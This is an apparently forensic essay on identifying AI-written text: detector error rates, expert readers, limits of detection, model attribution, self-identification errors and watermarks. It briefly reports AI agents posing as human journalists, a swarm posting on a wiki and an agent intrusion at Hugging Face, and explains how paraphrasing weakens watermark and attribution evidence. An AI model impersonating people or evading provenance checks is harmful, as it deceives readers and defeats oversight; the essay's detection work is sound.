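*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) describes a way to set detector thresholds by error rate. The user chooses a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate they will accept, and adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under it on texts known to be human. Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors and one open detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages from each of four models. Only Pangram met a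 cap of 0.5% without missing many more machine texts.

They also report results at thresholds they fitted separately to each genre. For Pangram, the best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. An examiner with one disputed text cannot tune a detector this way, so the results at a fixed threshold are more useful.

A product's labels also depend on a threshold. Pangram and GPTZero can both label a text "mixed", meaning partly machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both had very low false-positive rates for the label "AI" on admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Also counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. An examiner should therefore decide in advance which labels count as a flag.

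Pangram did well even on passages under 50 words, wrongly flagging at most 2.5% of the human ones in any genre. But there were only 160 such passages, and the error rates for news are probably based on nine articles, since they are all multiples of one ninth. Originality.ai rejected some of these passages as too short, which is sensible.

### Asking an experienced reader

People can be as accurate as the best software if they know what to look for. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each reader gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written explanation. The four who seldom or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence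 at 4 out of 5 on average.

Five people who frequently used language models for writing judged whether each of 300 articles was machine-written. Half of the articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and the group's majority vote was wrong on one article. The readers looked for overused words such as "testament", formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings.

But a court would usually hear one expert, and individuals were much less reliable than the vote. One of the five caught only 17% of the plain o1-pro articles. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. A reader who testifies should first take a blind test on similar texts, including some from current models.

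General-purpose language models can now do this reading as well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave each model a single document and asked it for observations with quotations, then for the share of the prose that AI had produced, counting 0.5 or more as a flag. GPT-4o (2024) was right about the prose 55% of the time on a sample of 860 documents, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The older finding that models struggle to recognise machine text, including their own, is therefore out of date. A model can judge the wording of a post even though it still has no memory of having written it.

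The explanations may not be the real reasons for the verdict, even though they look useful for a court. In nearly a tenth of its explanations for wholly human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date that placed the text before language models. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

### The error rates so far

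Epoch AI also tested three commercial detectors, using the versions available in June 2026. The test used 495 human passages of about 500 words from blogs, fiction and scientific papers, and 297 passages that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from simple prompts. The much larger test by Desai and colleagues covered 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and web text. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.

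| Test | Detector | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | Pangram | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3% to 2.7%, depending on the model |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| Russell and colleagues | Vote of five experienced readers | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 |
| Epoch AI, simple prompts | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
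| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | about 3% |

Where this table shows zero false positives, the true rate may still be above zero. By the rule of thumb from the discussion of error rates, finding no flags among 495 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The uncertainty is greater here because Epoch AI's 495 texts were five passages from each of 99 authors. Finding no flags among 9,687 texts is compatible with a rate of up to 0.03%, which would support a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for texts of the same kinds.

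Detectors disagree more on real-world texts than on benchmarks. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, but at least one detector was wrong about each of the 118. Newspapers probably contain more lightly edited and partly machine-written text than the benchmarks do.

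Agreement between detectors can also mislead. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) left the commercial Pangram 4 out of the main analysis in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* because its errors were too closely correlated with those of Pangram's open version. If an examiner runs both and they agree, the second result adds little evidence.

### Non-native writers

In the best-known failure of detectors, Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven of them misclassified an average of 61% of TOEFL essays as machine-written. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) offered a likely reason. Several of the detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is, and people writing in a second language may stick more closely to standard, predictable phrasing. According to the same paper, though, the evidence at the time was too thin to establish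 a bias.

Later work shows that error rates are not always high and depend heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, from the files of an English-editing company that employs one of the authors. Of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, a detector that ranks tokens by probability wrongly flagged 100% as machine-written, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. The detectors ran at their default settings, so the 100% figure mainly reflects a badly placed threshold.

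The company's native-speaking editors had also revised each manuscript. Their edits cut the false-positive rate of one classifier, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. If non-native phrasing caused the false positives, editing should have lowered the rate for every detector. The detectors respond to style differently, and the study has no drafts by native writers for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the error comes from writing in a second language.

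Park and colleagues did not test commercial detectors. A near-zero overall false-positive rate for a commercial detector is reassuring, but the rate could still be high for a particular group. If 1% of the writers in a test are non-native and the detector wrongly flags a tenth of their texts, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. This could matter on DSEWiki, where a plausible alternative to a machine author is a German programmer writing in English. The examiner would need a false-positive rate for such writers.

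Many non-native writers now also use AI to polish their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of them after light AI refinement. Such a flag may be correct about the wording even when the ideas are entirely the writer's own.

### Is detection possible at all?

Some researchers argue that no detector can work reliably as models improve. Their argument uses total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources of text assign to any one set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

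The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Adding up this ceiling over all false-positive rates gives the result of Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector would catch at most 11% of machine texts.

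The theorem is correct, but AUROC is an average over texts and can hide strong evidence in one of them. Suppose one machine text in ten contains a stray phrase no person would write, and the rest are indistinguishable from human writing. The total variation distance is then 0.1 and detection looks hopeless, but the phrase is nearly conclusive evidence of machine authorship in any text that contains it.

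Sadasivan and colleagues also predicted that the TV between human and machine text would shrink as models got better at imitating people. Their evidence came from toy models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the 2026 tests count against the prediction so far. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags 0.01% of human ones, TV must be at least about 0.97 for those texts. At several hundred words, text that models write in their usual style is still very different from human text. Text from a model told to imitate a particular person may be much closer.

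Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, makes a subtler objection, which is that "human text" is not one source. If a share of writers are within a distance δ of the model's style, then

average false-positive rate ≥ share × (detection rate − δ).

If 10% of writers are within 0.05 of the model, a detector that catches 80% of machine texts would flag at least 7.5% of human texts. Nobody has measured what share of writers are that close. Garland supports a range of 5% to 20% partly with the TOEFL result, but a better detector might distinguish two groups that crude detectors confuse. Pangram 4.1's results imply that writers this close to the model contributed well under 0.1% of the human texts that Desai and colleagues used. The share could still be much larger among people doing a narrow, formulaic task.

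### Pooling a swarm's posts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound for a single text but reply that investigators often have many. Small differences add up across texts, and the number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV². Suppose a trait appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human ones, which makes TV 0.1 if nothing else differs. One post is almost useless, but with 1,000 independent posts from one source, an examiner who only counts the trait will misjudge whether the source is human or machine less than once in 1,000 tries.

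The wiki agents left about 18,000 posts, but the reply fits them poorly because the posts were far from independent. The agents worked on similar tasks, read one another's messages and reused phrases. If the trait has a correlation of only 0.05 between any two posts, 18,000 posts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the examiner in the example would be wrong about a third of the time. Collecting more posts from the same swarm would hardly help. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples, as the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains, but an examiner would still have to estimate how strong the dependence is.

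The reply also depends on all the texts coming from one source. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a Twitter account, where the posts are already grouped by account. On the German wiki, each self-chosen name had only about five posts. To pool thousands of posts, an examiner has to group them by timing, addresses or shared phrases, which already means attributing them to a common source.

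Even if the examiner groups the posts by address or time rather than by how they sound, the pool may contain a hoaxer's posts. A strong result for the pool therefore supports the claim that machines wrote most of it, but not the claim that a machine wrote any particular disputed post.

### Notes, links and code

The texts that agents leave on public sites are often much shorter than the essays and articles in the detector tests. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words, and Visokay and colleagues excluded web pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. DSEWiki saves edits of 65 characters, perhaps 15 tokens of English. At that length, a flag from Binoculars has a likelihood ratio of two or three.

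The kind of text matters as well as its length. A detector works because there are usually many ways to word an idea, and people and models choose differently. A list of links offers almost no such choice. Its addresses are hard to predict and its layout is easy to predict, whether a person or a model wrote it, so a perplexity score mostly measures the mix of the two. Code has a fixed syntax, and programmers copy a lot of it. An agent's note may also consist mainly of text that people wrote, copied from search results.

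A good detector can do badly on unfamiliar material such as mathematics. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested detectors on proofs and prose passages from scientific papers that models had rewritten. Given the original typesetting code, Pangram 4 caught 80% of the prose passages by the strongest models but only 36% of the proofs. When the researchers moved its threshold to allow 0.1% false positives on such papers, it caught 88% of the proofs. Its score already distinguished most of the rewritten proofs, but the default threshold was wrong for that kind of text. The researchers also trained detectors on mathematical writing, with detection rates of around 90%.

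Something similar might work for agents' notes, but an examiner should test it first. The human samples could come from the wiki's older pages and from similar programming wikis, all written before late 2022. The examiner could produce the machine samples by running current agents on similar tasks in a closed environment. The closest published test is probably *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), in which Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human and 200 machine texts, including Wikipedia pages and Reddit posts. But those texts were ordinary prose, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.5% could still make no errors on 200 human texts.

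Without a suitable test, the examiner should report that the text is too short or too unusual to classify. Janga and Zhan's method likewise gives no verdict at any length where the detector catches too few machine texts. The examiner should also decline to classify a text in a language the detector handles badly. Binoculars caught only 15% of machine texts on a benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used for languages other than English, so its failure to flag a German post would be almost no evidence that a person wrote it.

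### A machine-written site with an unknown operator

Detectors are most useful on news articles, which are much easier to classify. The Wire by Acutus, a news website that started on 29 December 2025, appears to have no human contributors. Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group the Midas Project, investigated the site, and Futurism reported the findings (Landymore, *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*). The detector Pangram classed 97% of the site's articles as fully or partly AI-generated.

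That figure combines two labels, so it alone doesn't rule out human reporters who used AI to edit their copy. The site's public code makes this unlikely, because it had fields for background information that the AI would use in "writing the story" and for questions that an "AI interviewer" would ask. The review process had four automated steps and one human step, and took a median of 44 seconds. Someone calling himself Michael Chen, supposedly a reporter for the site, emailed an advocacy group's general counsel to ask for a written interview, but web searches found no such journalist.

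The evidence about who runs the site is far weaker. Only four posts on X linked to it, and two were by Patrick Hynes, who heads a public relations firm. His firm works for Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funds that group. Model Republic inferred that the group "may be using Acutus" to push its agenda. Each step has an ordinary explanation, since public relations people share articles for many reasons and their firms have many clients. Even if the inference is right, the fundraising group would be running the site, not OpenAI.

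Pangram's result does not help decide between these possibilities. It would be equally probable whether a group with ties to OpenAI or an unconnected publisher ran the site, so its likelihood ratio on that question is 1. The result also does not identify the model, and a group with ties to OpenAI could use another company's model anyway. An investigator would need the site's hosting and payment records, or the account behind its "AI interviewer", to identify the operator.

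## Identifying which model wrote the text

Models have writing habits, so the wording of a text can also help identify which one produced it. An examiner can compare the text with samples from candidate models, or measure how probable its wording is under each model. Both methods do much better in experiments than they are likely to in a real case, where the true source may not be among the candidates.

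### Where the habits come from

Language models learn from much the same web text, but they can write differently because developers then train them further on examples of good answers, and each company chooses its own examples. Random steps in training also make models differ. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) cites work by Suzuki and colleagues, who found identifiable differences even between models with identical training data.

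Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier converts each answer into a list of numbers that represent its wording and meaning, and training adjusts the conversion until answers from different models get clearly different numbers. On 1,000 further answers from each model, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

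Much of the difference is in vocabulary. A simpler classifier that only counted words and pairs of words was right 85.5% of the time. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", for example, and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Formatting also helps. A classifier was still right 73.1% of the time when the researchers replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. An examiner would lose that clue on a site that strips formatting.

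The habits also remain detectable after rewriting. Sun and colleagues had another model reword the answers, translate them into Chinese or summarise them, and classifiers identified the original model with 91.4%, 91.8% and 58.1% accuracy respectively. However, they trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text. An examiner in a real case seldom knows whether anyone reworded the text, or with what tool, and could expect lower accuracy.

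### How the task changes the style

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of eight models from different families had written an answer. They were right 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 56% after they paraphrased the answers and removed the formatting, punctuation, capitals, and opening and closing words. It was about 22% when they used only the first 50 words of these altered answers.

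The kind of task mattered just as much. Accuracy was between 85% and 95% on explanations, arguments and creative writing. It was only 36% when the models had to rewrite a passage and 39% when they had to combine information from given sources, probably because those tasks leave a model less freedom. An agent that looks things up and posts what it found is doing something close to combining information from given sources.

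Simple instructions about style have less effect. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to keep to 100 words, accuracy in identifying them fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. An instruction to avoid formatting reduced it to 91.4%. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted an open model to the style of each of five model families and attributed a text to the family whose adapted model gave it the highest probability. Accuracy was 99.7% on familiar topics, and 98.0% when the topics were new and the source models were told to adopt a persona.

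But an agent's input may include web pages, error messages and notes from other agents as well as a persona, and the agent can copy phrases from any of them. The agents on the German wiki read one another's messages, so different models posting there could have come to sound alike. None of these studies tested text that agents wrote after a long series of searches, so the reported error rates may not apply to such text.

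### When the true source is not on the list

Most of these experiments use closed-set attribution, in which the classifier has to choose one of the listed candidates. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the true source is not among them by leaving each model out of the training data in turn and then giving the classifier that model's answers. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

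In open-set attribution, the classifier can also label a text "none of these", usually when its confidence is below a threshold. For *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words. They trained classifiers on nine of the models and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each model. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong attributions and missed ones.

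| Test | Source among the candidates | Source missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, five chatbots | 97.1% correct | 82.8% of Grok's answers attributed to ChatGPT |
| Shetty and colleagues, word-sequence classifier | F1 of 0.96 | F1 of 0.28 |
| Shetty and colleagues, DeTeCtive | F1 of 0.95 | F1 of 0.49 |
| Shetty and colleagues, TRACE | F1 of 0.91 | F1 of 0.58 |

TRACE, the researchers' own method, uses a small language model to measure how uncertain the next token is at each point in a text, then compares the pattern of changes with patterns from known models. Its open-set score varied a lot between random splits of the data. Adapting it to texts under 10,000 tokens remains an open problem, so a wiki note is far too short for it.

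Ko and colleagues also let their method reject a text if none of the adapted models fit it better than the original open model did. They tested this on texts from two models with no reported connection to the candidates, which were GPT, Claude and Gemini. The method still attributed 25% of one model's texts and 32% of the other's to one of the three candidates.

An examiner who can still question the agent has better options. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites LLMmap, a tool that identifies 42 model versions with eight prepared queries. Such tests can still mistake an unknown model for a known one. *DistDNA* (2026) compares a model's responses with those of known models. At one reported setting, it wrongly attributed 18% of samples from unknown models to known ones and rejected about 15% of samples from known models. The agent's answers also identify only the model running now, which the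 operator may have changed since the disputed post.

Desai and colleagues did without the list. They showed stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies to language models and asked which model had written each one. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies.

An examiner can check for specific habits described in the explanations that came with the answers. GPT's news articles had hedged claims, mentions of gaps in the evidence and no comma before "and" in a list. Claude's had spaces around dashes and tended to end on a quotation, while Gemini's included invented named sources. These habits belong to models of late 2026, and a person can easily copy the punctuation.

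### Versions, distilled models and fine-tuned copies

Identifying the company is much easier than identifying the model. According to Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and the strongest detectors usually named an older model from the same company. In the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents ran on several OpenAI models, these detectors might have identified OpenAI but probably not the right model.

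Related models are also hard for closed-set classifiers to tell apart. Sun and colleagues correctly identified which of four sizes of Qwen 2.5 had written a text 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues distinguished between pairs of Llama models with 61% to 72% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Computer code may be an exception, since Mikros describes a classifier that distinguished programs written by closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with over 97% accuracy.

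Classifiers are less accurate on new model versions because they learn from older ones. Ko and colleagues trained a classifier on the oldest of four versions in each model family and tested it on the other three. Its accuracy in naming the family fell from 99.7% to 84.3%, and to 74.3% when the topics were also new.

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can make the two models write alike. Ko and colleagues tested six models known to have been distilled from GPT, Claude or Gemini, and their method attributed most of each model's texts to its teacher. Modarres and colleagues could nevertheless distinguish three distilled models from their teachers, with accuracies of 75%, 78% and 99.6%. The risk of attributing a distilled model's text to its teacher is therefore greatest when the teacher is on the list of candidates and the distilled model is not.

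An attribution can depend heavily on which models are considered as candidates. When the only candidates were GPT, Claude and Gemini, Ko and colleagues found that 85% of texts by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, most resembled Claude. When Desai and colleagues gave K2.6 texts to Fable 5.2 without a fixed list of candidates, it correctly named Moonshot for 77% of them.

A free choice did not help with the next release. The three best detectors in the same study attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, and at least 89% of those by GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese company. That fits Anthropic's reports that Chinese companies had distilled its models, although a similar style alone does not prove distillation. If an examiner's detector attributes a text to Claude, the likelihood ratio for Claude over Kimi K3 is at most 1 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.1, though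 the same result could be strong evidence for Claude over GPT.

Anyone can also fine-tune an open-weight model by training it a little further on texts of their choice. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. The style of a fine-tuned copy may therefore reveal more about its last training texts than about the underlying model. Small adjustments are harder to detect. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama in steps of increasing strength. The altered models became easier to distinguish from the original with each step, but the researchers could distinguish each model from the one a step before it hardly better than by guessing.

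### Building a reference sample

An examiner can avoid some of these errors with a reference sample made for the case. Suppose the disputed text is a 150-word note about crime statistics that appeared on a wiki in June 2026. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. List the candidates that the other evidence suggests, and add some that it does not, including related versions and models that may have learned from a candidate's outputs.
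2. Use the versions that were available in June, since a provider can change the model behind a product name.
3. Give each model the same task, tools and saved web pages, and ask for a note of similar length. If the real instructions are unknown, write several plausible sets.
4. Run every combination many times, since the output varies.
5. Keep some tasks out of training and use them only to measure errors.
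6. Repeat the analysis with each candidate left out, to see how often the method wrongly names one of the others.

Dividing the sample by task in the fifth step is important because the classifier may seem more accurate than it is if notes about the same statistics appear in both the training and test data.

Differences between models are also easier to see when every candidate does the same task. Modarres and colleagues averaged the numerical representations of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracted the average from each one, which removes much of what the prompt dictates. This raised the accuracy of a classifier based on meaning from 66% to 84%. An examiner can do the same only with the original prompt or a good reconstruction of it.

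The sample does not need to be enormous. Ko and colleagues correctly identified the family of new versions 80% of the time with 1,000 texts per family, and 84% with about 30,000. But agent runs with many searches are slow and expensive, and a few dozen texts per candidate would leave the error rates very uncertain.

Sometimes an outsider cannot build the sample. Once a provider retires a model, nobody else can run it unless the weights are public. One of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion was an unreleased internal OpenAI model, so outsiders could not have sampled it even at the time. The results for new versions suggest that a released model from the same company is a poor substitute.

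The provider of a withdrawn model may still have the weights, and a court could order it to generate samples while the other side's expert watches. Otherwise, the examiner can look for texts saved from the model while it was available, though these will rarely come from the same kind of task as the disputed text. If there are none, the examiner should name the model in the report as an untested alternative.

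### The text's likelihood under each candidate

If an examiner can get token probabilities from two candidates, A and B, they can compare the models directly:

log likelihood ratio = sum over tokens of (log probability under A − log probability under B).

The probability of each token depends on everything before it, including the prompt. If the average difference in log probability is 0.05 per token in favour of A, the total over 200 tokens is 10, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

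That figure would be correct only if the examiner knew everything in the model's input. An agent's input may include pages of search results that made an otherwise unlikely phrase almost certain. Without those pages, the calculation can strongly favour the wrong model. The examiner should therefore treat the sum as a score, calculate it for reference texts by both models, and see how often each model's texts score close to the disputed text.

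A few unusual tokens can also dominate the sum. Ko and colleagues limited how much any single token could contribute, which raised their accuracy on new versions from 78% to 83%.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) presents a test that needs only one candidate model. It compares the text's average surprise per token under that model (the logarithm of its perplexity) with the value expected for the model's own output. The two values get closer as the text gets longer if the model wrote it, but a gap usually remains if another source did.

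The test's null hypothesis, the claim it tries to reject, is in effect that a source other than A wrote the text. A false positive therefore means attributing another source's text to A. The mathematical guarantee covers only sources distinguishable from A, so it offers little protection against attributing a close copy's text to A.

The amount of text needed depends on the size of the gap. Radvand and colleagues prove that the error rates fall exponentially with length, so that doubling a long text roughly squares them, and 1% becomes 0.01%. For a rough estimate, suppose that tokens are independent, that the gap is Δ per token and that surprise varies between tokens with a standard deviation of σ. To catch 80% of A's texts with 1% false positives takes about

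n = (3.17 × σ ÷ Δ)² tokens.

If σ is 2 and Δ is 0.5, that is about 160 tokens. If Δ is 0.2, as it might be for a related model, it is about 1,000 tokens.

An examiner may also lack access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can calculate them for an open-weight model, and OpenAI's programming interface provides some, but Anthropic's provides none. An examiner can estimate missing probabilities by repeatedly asking the model for the next token. Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples usually worked nearly as well as exact probabilities. If each token needs 1,000 samples, a 200-token note would need 200,000.

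### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of evidence, the order of a model's training texts. Language models tend to retain recent training texts better than early ones, somewhat like a palimpsest, a page that someone has erased and written on again.

Developers normally shuffle the training texts at random. The null hypothesis is that the disputed text is independent of this particular training run. If so, the text should have no systematic connection with the order of the shuffle, whether a person or an unrelated model wrote it, so the examiner does not need a list of every other possible author. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a connection at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

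The researchers tried two versions. In the one that needs less computation, they count how many short sequences of tokens the disputed text shares with each batch of training data, and check whether later batches have more matches. This takes a lot of text. With output from the model Pythia, the median p-value was 0.3 at 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.025 at 1.28 million. If the German wiki's 18,000 posts averaged 50 tokens, they would total 900,000 tokens.

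The other version needs only a few hundred tokens, but someone has to repeat the last stage of the model's training on the same data in different random orders. They then test whether the disputed text is unusually probable under the original model compared with the retrained copies. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For a model with seven billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the results were above 0.06. These p-values are approximate, and the experiment had only two comparison models.

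Few people could run either version on a commercial model, because the developer keeps the training records private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of them, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A low p-value would not distinguish the original model from a fine-tuned copy, since both come from the same training run. Further training can also hide the connection. In the small-model experiments, the retraining test lost its power after fine-tuning on as few documents as 1% of the number used in the original training.

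Reading a p-value of 0.001 as a 99.9% chance that the model wrote the text repeats the prosecutor's fallacy. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the examiner also needs to know how often the test succeeds when the model did write the text.

### When the text names its own model

The statement "I am Claude" in a public post is weak evidence that Claude wrote it, even if nobody is trying to deceive, because a model learns what to call itself from training texts and instructions, and both can be wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classifies such mistakes, including giving the wrong name and crediting the wrong company.

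Models still sometimes name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models did so at least once. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, and some named more than one. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A statement that names one of the best-known companies is therefore weaker evidence than one that names an obscure developer. Neither study reports what share of ordinary posts contain a false claim, which an examiner would need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

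Models identify their exact version even less reliably. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) tested recent Claude and OpenAI models by asking what they were without giving them any instructions. The models identified their family, but not their version or whether they were the larger or smaller model in the range. Chat products normally supply those details in the instructions. An exact version number in an agent's post therefore probably came from the agent's instructions or from something it had read. The number may help identify the deployment, but the operator could have put any version in the instructions.

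How a model identifies itself can also change between releases or after an update. Antipov (2026), in *Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента*, reported in July that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 had called themselves Claude in some conversations. A day earlier, RedUSERS (2026) had published an article headlined *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* ("Kimi no longer introduces itself as Claude"). To measure how often a model misidentifies itself, an examiner should test the version from the date of the post.

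Kimi K3 is especially easy to misidentify because its style resembles Claude's. If it wrote a post that said "I am Claude", a detector would probably also attribute the post to Claude, and both the statement and the attribution would be wrong. Training on Claude's outputs could cause both errors, so an examiner should not count the statement and the style as two independent pieces of evidence.

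## Checking for watermarks and digital signatures

Some providers now mark their models' text, which can give much stronger evidence than writing style. A watermark is part of the wording, so it stays with the text when someone copies it. A digital signature is a separate code attached to a file or web request. It is practically impossible to forge without the signer's secret key, but it is easy to lose.

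### The green-list watermark

In the scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, often called KGW after the first three authors, the software takes these steps before the model writes each token:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses the number to divide the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
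3. It raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

If many tokens would fit, the bonus often leads the model to choose a green one. If one token is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model will write it whichever list it is on.

To check a text, an examiner with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. This needs neither the model nor the prompt, a great advantage over calculating a text's likelihood under each candidate model. A writer who knows nothing of the key should hit the green list by chance with a share of γ of their tokens. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

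z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a text has 200 tokens. By chance, about 50 of them would be green. If 90 are green, z is about 6.5. The usual threshold is 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed. A 40-token text with 18 green tokens has the same green share, 45%, but its z is 2.9. At that share, a 15-token note, about the shortest that DSEWiki saved, would have a z of 1.8. If someone rewrites the 200-token text and 58 tokens in the new version are green, z falls to 1.3, which about one in ten unmarked texts would exceed.

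The formula also relies on an approximation that is poor for short texts. For an unmarked 40-token text, it gives a chance of about 1 in 570 of finding 18 or more green tokens, but the exact binomial calculation gives about 1 in 215. An examiner should use the exact figure.

Repetition causes false positives too. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name ten times gets ten green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once. This correction matters for agents' notes, which may repeat the same label on every line.

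With γ set to 0.5, the researchers detected 98.4% of watermarked news-style texts of 200 tokens. Most of the texts they missed were predictable, including passages the model had memorised from its training data.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens. It uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each round.

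In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. It pairs them at random and keeps the token with the higher first-round score from each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares their second-round scores. The last two compete on their third-round scores, and the winner becomes the next token. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing them all.

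The detector computes the scores of every token in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average somewhat more, depending on how much choice the model had. In a single round with two equally likely words, the draw produces two different words half the time. The winner's score, which is either 0 or 1, averages 0.75 when the words differ and 0.5 when they are the same, so the overall average is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the average is only 0.505.

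This kind of tournament leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average across all keys. The software can further protect quality by leaving a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already occurred in the same order. A repetitive log can therefore carry less evidence than a more varied log of the same length.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, with the detection threshold set for 1% false positives (*Watermarks Without Verification*). The detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose texts and in 56% to 59% of 400-token texts. On computer code it did little better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with the watermark on and off.

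### Who holds the key and what a mark names

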